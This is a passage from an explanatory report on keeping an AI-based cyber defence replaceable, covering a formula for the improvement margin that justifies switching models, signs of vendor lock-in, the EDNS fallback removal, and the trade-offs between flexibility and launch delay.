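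The agency should also test the defence against each major new AI model. Expert review of every release would take too long, so engineers can run the automatic tests first and ask for a review only if the new model does clearly better.

Finally, the agency needs a trigger margin, the improvement that would justify a replacement. A simple estimate is

*m* = *S* / (*v* × *T*)

where *m* is the margin in percentage points, *S* is the switching cost, *v* is the yearly value of each extra percentage point, and *T* is the number of years until the agency expects to switch again. Suppose the system handles 1,000 flaws a year and each correct repair saves $1,500. One percentage point is ten more repairs, or $15,000 a year. If the agency expects to switch again in a year, replacing the whole system for $150,000 requires a lead of 10 points, but replacing only the model for $30,000 requires just 2.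 Separate parts therefore let the agency benefit from smaller improvements.

However, the agency may not be able to measure such a small lead. In the example with models A and B, a lead of 15 cases out of 200, or 7.5 points, could have been due to chance. The agency would need many more cases to detect a lead of 2 points.

Some events should override the timetable. Housley advises starting a replacement as soon as people know of a flaw that attackers could exploit in practice. If the flaw is bad enough, users may have to refuse the old method before the new one is widely available, and accept that some connections will fail.

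Housley also describes an easy way to give notice of changes. Some internet standards mark a requirement with a minus sign if it is expected to be weakened or dropped, and with a plus sign if it is expected to become compulsory. An agency could mark its formats in the same way, so other organisations do not build new systems around one it plans to retire.

### Signs of lock-in

Lock-in often shows in everyday decisions before anyone tries to replace the whole defence.

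| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff reject new tools as incompatible before testing how well they work | Find the interface that causes the problem and get a price for a converter |
| A fallback mode has no closing date, or the date keeps moving | Find out who still uses it, help them to move and set a firm date |
| Nobody has changed the model for a year | Run the second model for a day |
| Each exit rehearsal takes longer than the last | List the connections that people have added since |
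| Staff describe what they need by naming the current system's screens | Rewrite the requirements as results |
| Only the current system can pass the acceptance tests | Check whether the tests reward results or just similar output |

Fallback modes are particularly easy to leave in place. The system that looks up internet addresses has a mechanism called EDNS for adding new features. Some servers could not handle EDNS, so developers made other software work without it when necessary. As Thomson and Pauly describe, this workaround became widespread, and operators removed it on an agreed day in 2019. Removing it took a great deal of coordination, and most users lost access to a small number of servers that still had the fault.

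### Whether replaceable systems are weaker or slower to launch

Building for replacement can make a defence worse at first. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that mechanisms for swapping algorithms add complexity. Housley accepts that a protocol with one fixed algorithm is simpler, because it needs no negotiation and administrators have nothing to configure. But if someone breaks that algorithm, the only remedy is to write, build and install a new version of the protocol.

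Flexible systems can be faster than fixed ones. When Cloudflare switched to choosing a method for each server, the slowest tenth of connections took more than 150 milliseconds less to set up. The comparison favours flexibility, though, because the old fixed choice had suited so many servers badly.

Delaying the launch can cost more. In the earlier two-period example, the early defence's protection was worth $1 million, and each percentage point off the chance of getting stuck was worth $80,000. If the first period lasts a year, a month's delay loses about $83,000 of protection, so an extra month of design work is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of getting stuck by slightly more than one point. If a serious threat makes the protection worth $6 million, the same delay loses $500,000, and the work would have to lower the chance by more than six points.

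An agency in a hurry can launch with version numbers, exportable records, a separate file of rules and a tested way to switch the defence off. It can add a second model and tidy up the tools later. It has less freedom with hardware, because some chips can't be given new algorithms after they leave the factory. For those, Barker and colleagues recommend the most conservative algorithms available. A hospital buying a device to use for ten years should therefore check first that the manufacturer can update its protection, or choose a device whose protection is strong enough to last that long.
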